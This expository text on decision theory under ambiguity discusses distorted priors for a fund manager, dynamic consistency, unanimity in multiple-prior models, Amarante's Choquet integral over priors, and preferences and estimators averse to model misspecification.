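The concave envelope closes the gap. Expected utility computed with the envelope is concave in the strategy, so Sion's theorem applies if the continuity conditions hold. In the solution, final wealth is either 0 or well above the threshold. The envelope equals the original utility at all these wealth levels, so the strategy has the same value with either function for every Q.

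For φ(x) = −exp(−γx), the distorted probability of the 9 per cent return falls as follows.

| γ | 0.01 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the higher return | 0.799 | 0.694 | 0.423 | 0.108 | 0.090 |

We can check these figures against the formula for exponentially tilted weights. If Δ is the difference between the manager's expected utilities under the two returns, the odds on the higher return are 4 exp(−γΔ). The table implies Δ = 0.57 at γ = 3 and 0.25 at γ = 15. We would expect a smaller gap at γ = 15 if a more pessimistic manager holds less stock.

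The results for power functions fail a similar check. With relative ambiguity aversion a, the minimising weights are proportional to μ(θ)/g(θ)^a, which is the rule for the geometric mean when a = 1. Borgonovo and colleagues report a distorted probability of 0.238 at a = 0.1, which would require the expected utilities under the two returns to differ by a factor of about 10¹¹. But the fixed part of the fee guarantees a utility of 0.28, and the best strategy gives an expected utility of only about 4 even if the manager knows that the return is 9 per cent. Given these bounds, the distorted probability must be at least about 0.75. The shift towards the lower return is in the right direction, but its reported size at low levels of aversion cannot be correct.

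Borgonovo and colleagues present their method as a way to make smooth ambiguity preferences dynamically consistent. The manager computes the distorted prior once, from her initial wealth and the full ten years, and then updates it by Bayes' rule. Anyone who updates a fixed prior this way is content to carry out her original plan. If the manager instead updated her undistorted prior of 0.8 and solved the problem again halfway through, she would generally get a different worst case and a different strategy.

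A chooser who uses the geometric mean in the urn with two compositions can face the same conflict. As before, she wins if the ball is yellow and otherwise bets on red or black. Before the announcement, the plan to bet on black is worth 0.667 and the plan to bet on red 0.645. After "not yellow", Bayes' rule changes the weights on the two compositions from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.375, 0.625). If she applies the geometric mean again, red is worth 0.484 and black 0.481, so she switches to red. The plan to bet on black has the same chance of winning under both compositions, so its minimising weights are also (0.5, 0.5). If she uses these as her prior, updates them and takes plain expectations, both bets are worth 1/2 and she has no reason to switch.

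The consistency therefore depends on fixing the minimising prior at the start. The manager follows the strategy she would have committed to on the first day. To remain content with it, she must treat the distorted prior as her own belief. That prior depends on her fee and initial wealth as well as on what she knows about the stock.

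## What the scenario set adds, and what its priors mean

Every dual formula yields a minimising distribution like the fund manager's distorted prior. Whether this distribution can count as a belief depends partly on what the scenario set adds to the formula.

### The same preferences with more structure

Let Φ be monotone, concave and translation-invariant. The profile m_X is linear in the list of utilities u(X), and adding k to every utility adds k to every entry of the profile. V(X) = Φ(m_X) therefore has the same three properties as a function of u(X), so the theorem of Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini applies to V. Conversely, every variational preference has the form Φ(m_X), because the scenario set can consist of the priors that each make one state certain. The general theorem and theirs therefore cover the same preferences, so no choice of scenario set produces a new kind of behaviour.

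The scenario set instead makes the penalty infinite outside the closed convex hull of the priors. With the two urn compositions, the penalty depends on a single number, the chance of black between 1/6 and 1/2, rather than on a whole distribution over colours. The reduction is larger for a coin tossed forever, where a penalty on weights covers only distributions over the coin's bias rather than every distribution over infinite sequences of heads and tails.

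### Unanimity

We can tell whether a preference has this structure by checking whether choices satisfy unanimity, which Fadina and colleagues call scenario monotonicity. Unanimity requires that if one act has at least as high an expected utility as another under every prior in the scenario set, it is at least as good overall. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) call this condition consistency when it links their two preference relations. They argue that a person who violates it can be shown to be wrong, because there are compelling reasons for the opposite preference.

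Unanimity makes two acts with the same profile equally good, so V(X) = Φ(m_X) for some monotone Φ. If the preference is variational, Φ inherits concavity and translation invariance on the profiles of available acts, and the method for niveloids extends Φ to the other profiles. The online appendix to *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* uses the same steps to construct a more general aggregator.

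When utilities can take any real value, a variational preference satisfies unanimity exactly when its penalty c is infinite outside the closed convex hull. If c is infinite there, only mixtures of the priors and their limits affect the minimum, and an act that is at least as good under every prior is at least as good under all of these. For the converse, suppose Q lies outside the hull. A separating hyperplane, after we add a constant, gives a list of utilities f with

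E_Q[f] < 0 ≤ E_θ[f] for every θ.

Unanimity makes tf worth at least 0 for every t > 0. But by the dual formula, tf is worth at most tE_Q[f] + c(Q), which is negative for large t if c(Q) is finite. So c(Q) is infinite.

The multiplier preference with equal chances for the three colours fails this test because it values the bet on red below 1/3, even though the bet's expected utility is 1/3 under every composition.

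*Ambiguity and Robust Statistics* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, working paper 2011, journal article 2013) combines unanimity with a fuller description of the states. In its version of the urn, a state specifies both the composition and the colour of the ball. An act can then pay according to the composition, so any list of 61 numbers, one for each possible composition, is the profile of some act. Φ therefore has a value at every profile, and for a given u the penalty on weights is unique.

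If the states are only colours, the penalty on weights need not be unique, because we cannot tell from the choices whether the chooser puts weight on 30 black balls or splits it between 15 and 45.

The uniqueness result extends beyond urns to any setting in which the full state identifies the prior that generated it, as the long-run frequency of heads identifies the coin's bias. *Ambiguity and Robust Statistics* calls the identifiable priors pure models and derives similar formulas for smooth and for quasi-concave preferences. In *The Behavioral Implications of Statistical Decision Theory*, Furtado (2022) obtains a continuous aggregator for choices among statistical procedures. The aggregator is applied to a procedure's expected utilities at each value of an unknown parameter, and a condition close to unanimity makes it monotone.

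### Amarante's integral over priors

Massimiliano Amarante showed in 2009 that a Choquet integral over priors can represent a still larger class of preferences, including some that violate uncertainty aversion. The integral uses a capacity ν, which gives each set of priors a number between 0 and 1. The empty set gets 0, the full set gets 1, and no set gets less than any of its subsets, but the capacities of two disjoint sets need not sum to the capacity of their union. For a profile with two entries, the integral is the lower entry plus a fraction of the gap between them, where the fraction is the capacity of the prior with the higher entry.

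The aggregate value is the average if each urn composition has capacity 1/2, and the minimum if each has capacity 0. If each has capacity 1/4, the bet on black is worth 1/6 + (1/4)(1/3) = 1/4, the same as under Ellsberg's blend of half the average and half the minimum.

Amarante's theorem represents every preference that satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms other than uncertainty aversion as a Choquet integral over a convex set of priors. Schmeidler had characterised Choquet integrals as the monotone functionals for which the value of a sum of two profiles is the sum of their values whenever the profiles never rank a pair of priors in opposite ways. Because expected utility is linear in the prior, two non-constant profiles on a convex set that meet this condition must be positive multiples of each other, apart from an added constant. For such profiles, positive homogeneity and translation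 invariance already imply that values add up.

The existence of the integral therefore adds no restriction beyond the axioms, and neither does the maximum over penalty functions. The integral also excludes every aggregator that is not positively homogeneous, such as the one with a tolerance of 0.1. *Ambiguity and Robust Statistics* proves a sharper result for choosers who follow Schmeidler's non-additive model over states and respect unanimity. For these choosers, the integral runs over pure models only, and its capacity is unique.

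### Which priors choices reveal

With colours as states, each of the following pairs gives exactly the same choices.

| Chances of black in the scenario set | Aggregator |
|---|---|
| 1/6 and 1/2 | Half the average plus half the minimum |
| 0 and 2/3 | Three quarters of the average plus a quarter of the minimum |
| 1/4 and 5/12 | The minimum |
| 0, 1/6 and 1/2 | Half the average plus half the minimum of the last two entries |

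In every row the bet on black is worth 1/4 and the bet on red or yellow is worth 7/12, so a mild aggregator on a wide set can give the same values as a severe one on a narrow set. The last row shows that an aggregator need not depend on every entry, so choices can't prove that a prior is missing from the set.

Choices can show that a scenario set is too small. Suppose utilities are unbounded, and let R be the set of priors with a finite penalty, together with their limits. By the argument about unanimity, a scenario set can represent the preference if and only if its closed convex hull contains R. For the chooser in the table, R consists of the priors with a 1/3 chance of red and a chance of black between 1/4 and 5/12. For the chooser with a tolerance of 0.1, the chance of black ranges from 1/6 to 1/2.

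The comparisons that still hold after every mixture with a third act reveal R. Gilboa and colleagues use the fact that these comparisons form the largest part of the preference that satisfies independence in their proof linking their two relations.

Bets on colours identify only the convex hull of a set of priors, but acts that depend on the urn's composition can identify which priors are in the set. For example, a bet might win unless the urn holds exactly 30 black balls. Someone who takes the minimum over 15 and 45 black balls values it at 1, while someone who takes the minimum over every number from 15 to 45 values it at 0.

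*Ambiguity and Robust Statistics* reports that Peter Klibanoff, Sujoy Mukerji and Kyoungwon Seo use this kind of evidence to define relevant priors for repeated experiments. For the coin, a bias is relevant if a choice can depend on what an act pays on sequences whose long-run frequency is near that bias. An ordinary Bayesian who gives every bias some weight has a single prior in R, but every bias is relevant to her. Relevance is therefore closer than R to what a person thinks possible, though it still can't distinguish someone who rules a bias out from someone who considers it possible but disregards it.

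Gilboa and colleagues, like Nehring, warn that a set of priors derived from a person's choices need not match what that person has in mind. They add that even "hard evidence" for a set of priors involves judgment, much as a statistician must choose a significance level. A scenario set that comes from outside, such as a list of published climate models, avoids the first problem but still involves judgment.

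### Is the minimising prior a belief?

The best case for calling the minimising prior a belief comes from how a person values small changes to what she holds. Suppose the chooser with the exponential aggregator and γ = 6 holds a bet on black. Her minimising prior gives black a probability of 0.206 and yellow 0.460. If she adds a small stake to her position, each unit of utility staked on black is worth 0.206 to her and each unit staked on yellow 0.460, so at the margin she trades exactly as a Bayesian with that prior would.

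In a single decision, if swapping the maximum and the minimum leaves the value unchanged, the act the decision maker chooses also maximises expected utility under the minimising prior. She can then ask whether a reasonable person could hold that prior. If it is absurd, her scenario set is probably too wide or her penalty too low.

The argument against this reading is Nehring's point that the minimising prior changes with the act. If she holds a bet on yellow instead, the two figures swap, although her holdings are not evidence about the urn. On the other reading, the minimising prior is a by-product of duality that gives the slope of the aggregator at her current position. A stake on yellow is worth more to someone who holds a bet on black because it hedges that bet, and this extra value appears in the slope as a higher probability of yellow.

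Another, weaker objection to the belief reading is that a chance of 0.206 would require 18.6 black balls, which no urn contains. A Bayesian who gives positive weight to two compositions may also have a chance of black that matches no urn, and nobody denies that this is a belief about the next draw.

Because the prior depends on the act, reading it as a belief attributes contradictory opinions to one person across decisions. The by-product reading avoids this because it needs only one aggregator. Within one decision, the belief reading is harmless and offers a useful check.

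### When every listed prior may be wrong

Unanimity asks the chooser to follow the listed priors whenever they agree, which is less compelling if all of them could be wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a rule for someone who has this fear, such as a policy maker who relies on several simplified climate models. The listed priors q, which they call structured models, have a scientific or other substantive motivation. The rule also considers every other distribution p, at a penalty:

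V(X) = min_p { E_p[u(X)] + min_q c(p, q) }.

The function c(p, q) measures how far p departs from q and is zero only if the two are equal. The penalty on p is its distance, measured by c, from the nearest listed prior. A lower c means more fear of misspecification. If c is infinite whenever p differs from q, the decision maker has no such fear and the rule is maxmin expected utility over the listed priors.

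Exchanging the two minima gives

V(X) = min_q v_q(X), with v_q(X) = min_p { E_p[u(X)] + c(p, q) }.

The chooser first computes a robust value under each listed prior and then takes the lowest. If c is λ times relative entropy, the robust value under prior q is v_q(X) = −λ log E_q[exp(−u(X)/λ)].

The simplest example has one listed prior, which gives two states equal chances, and λ = 1. An act with utilities (1, 0) is worth

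−log( (e^(−1) + 1)/2 ) = 0.380.

The minimising distribution gives the first state a probability of 0.269, and the relative entropy adds 0.111. An act with utilities (1/2, 1/2) is worth 0.5, because no distribution can lower its expectation. Both acts have an expected utility of 0.5 under the only prior on the list, so their expectation profiles are the same, but their values differ. No aggregator Φ(m_X) can reproduce this difference.

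Within this family of rules, only the plain minimum satisfies unanimity. Let k be the lowest expected utility of X over the list. Each listed prior has a penalty of 0, so V(X) is at most k. X is also at least as good as a sure utility of k under every listed prior, so unanimity would make V(X) at least k, and therefore equal to k. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues therefore use unanimity to define neutrality towards misspecification. They also show that certainty independence would imply this neutrality, so their axioms use weak certainty independence instead.

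When c is a multiple of relative entropy, the chi-square divergence or a similar divergence, a bet on event A is at least as good as a bet on event B with the same prizes if A is at least as likely as B under every listed prior. This is because the robust value of such a bet under a listed prior q depends only on its chance of winning under q, and rises with that chance.

For the two urn compositions and λ = 1, the rule gives the values in the third column.

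| Bet | Lowest expected utility | Lowest robust value | Half the average plus half the minimum of the robust values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.333 | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| Black | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.178 |
| Red-or-yellow | 0.500 | 0.380 | 0.472 |
| Black-or-yellow | 0.667 | 0.547 | 0.547 |

Ellsberg's pattern appears here, though it does not under a multiplier preference with a single reference prior. But a bet on red is again worth less than a lottery with a known 1/3 chance of winning, which is hard to defend if the chooser has counted the red balls. Such a discount is more reasonable when the probability comes from a climate model, whose equations leave out much of the climate.

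Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues treat mixtures of the listed priors as less well motivated than the listed priors themselves, but as more than the "statistical artifacts" that fill the rest of the space. With relative entropy, adding mixtures to the list changes nothing, because the average of exp(−u(X)/λ) under a mixture lies between the averages under its component priors. With other divergences, a mixture can have a lower robust value than any of its components, which represents a dislike of hybrid models.

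### Aggregating robust values

Taking the lowest robust value is again an extreme choice. In the last column of the table, the chooser applies Ellsberg's blend to the robust values, which raises the value of the bet on black from 0.111 to 0.178. In general, let v_X be the profile of robust values and set V(X) = Φ(v_X). If Φ is monotone, concave and translation-invariant and the list is finite, Righi's result on combining convex risk measures applies with the signs reversed. It gives the following formula, in which Q_θ is the distribution that replaces the listed prior P_θ:

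V(X) = min_Q { E_Q[u(X)] + C(Q) }, with C(Q) = inf { α(μ) + Σ_θ μ(θ) c(Q_θ, P_θ) : Σ_θ μ(θ) Q_θ = Q }.

The preference is therefore variational over states. It depends on a profile of robust values rather than expected utilities, and C can be finite outside the convex hull of the list. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues propose this two-penalty rule and leave its full axiomatic analysis to later work. When both penalties are relative entropy, it is Hansen and Sargent's rule with separate coefficients for weights and priors, which reduces to a single penalty if the coefficients are equal.

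The same variational formula can represent different kinds of doubt. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent (2023) take the unknown parameter of a statistical model as the state. Each parameter value then fixes a lottery, computed as if the model were correct, and under the axioms for variational and multiplier preferences the penalty applies to the weights over parameters. They conclude that these axioms, though motivated by concern about misspecified models, represent doubt about the weights.

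In the coin example, a chooser who doubts only the weights thinks that every toss has the same bias but cannot settle on a distribution over biases. The other kind of doubt appears in a model by Larry Epstein and Kyoungwon Seo, which *Ambiguity and Robust Statistics* compares with its own. Their chooser cannot tell the tosses apart but allows that they may differ. This chooser averages over the possibilities with ordinary weights, and the ambiguity is about each toss.

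Maselli's *Misspecification Averse Preferences* (2025) uses behaviour to separate aversion to misspecification from aversion to not knowing which prior fits best. The states in this model reveal which listed prior fits best, so a chooser who still violates independence after learning this must distrust that prior itself. One person is more averse to misspecification than another exactly when her function c is lower, whatever their aggregators. She is more averse to not knowing which prior fits best exactly when her aggregator gives lower values, whatever their functions c. The rule that takes the lowest robust value doesn't allow this separation, since its aggregator is always the minimum. Maselli requires only that the aggregator be monotone, quasi-concave and equal to k at a constant profile k. These conditions allow rules without translation invariance, which generally lack an additive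 penalty.

Fear of misspecification also changes what the weights on the list mean, because μ(θ) cannot be the probability that P_θ is correct if every prior may be wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues suggest reading it as the probability that P_θ is the closest on the list to the correct distribution, as measured by c. One listed prior must be closest even if none is correct, so the weights can still sum to 1. But they depend on the choice of c, and this reading assumes that the closest prior is unique.

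*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) applies the rule to statistics. A researcher estimates a parameter θ from data that may not follow the distribution P_θ, and judges an estimator by the highest value of expected loss minus the penalty, over all parameters and distributions. This requires θ to have a meaning even if the model is wrong. For example, the average effect of a treatment still has a meaning if the researchers recruited too many friends of the first participants, but a parameter of an assumed utility function may have none if that function is wrong.

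Their new version combines the entropy penalty with hard constraints, so that a researcher can trust a model's implications for certain averages of the data but not for the whole distribution. With squared-error loss and no constraints, they prove that maximum likelihood, the standard estimator for someone who trusts the model, remains optimal in large samples. Fear of misspecification then raises the risk the researcher should expect but does not change the estimate. Adusumilli (2026) independently reaches a related conclusion for a wider range of loss functions. If the constraints cover higher moments, such as variances, the optimal estimator adds a linear correction to maximum likelihood.

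The size of that correction depends on a number for how concerned the researcher is about misspecification, which Andrews and colleagues acknowledge may be hard to specify. For problems with one parameter and one constraint, they find simple estimators that do not require this number and adapt to the unknown degree of concern nearly as well as far more flexible estimators.
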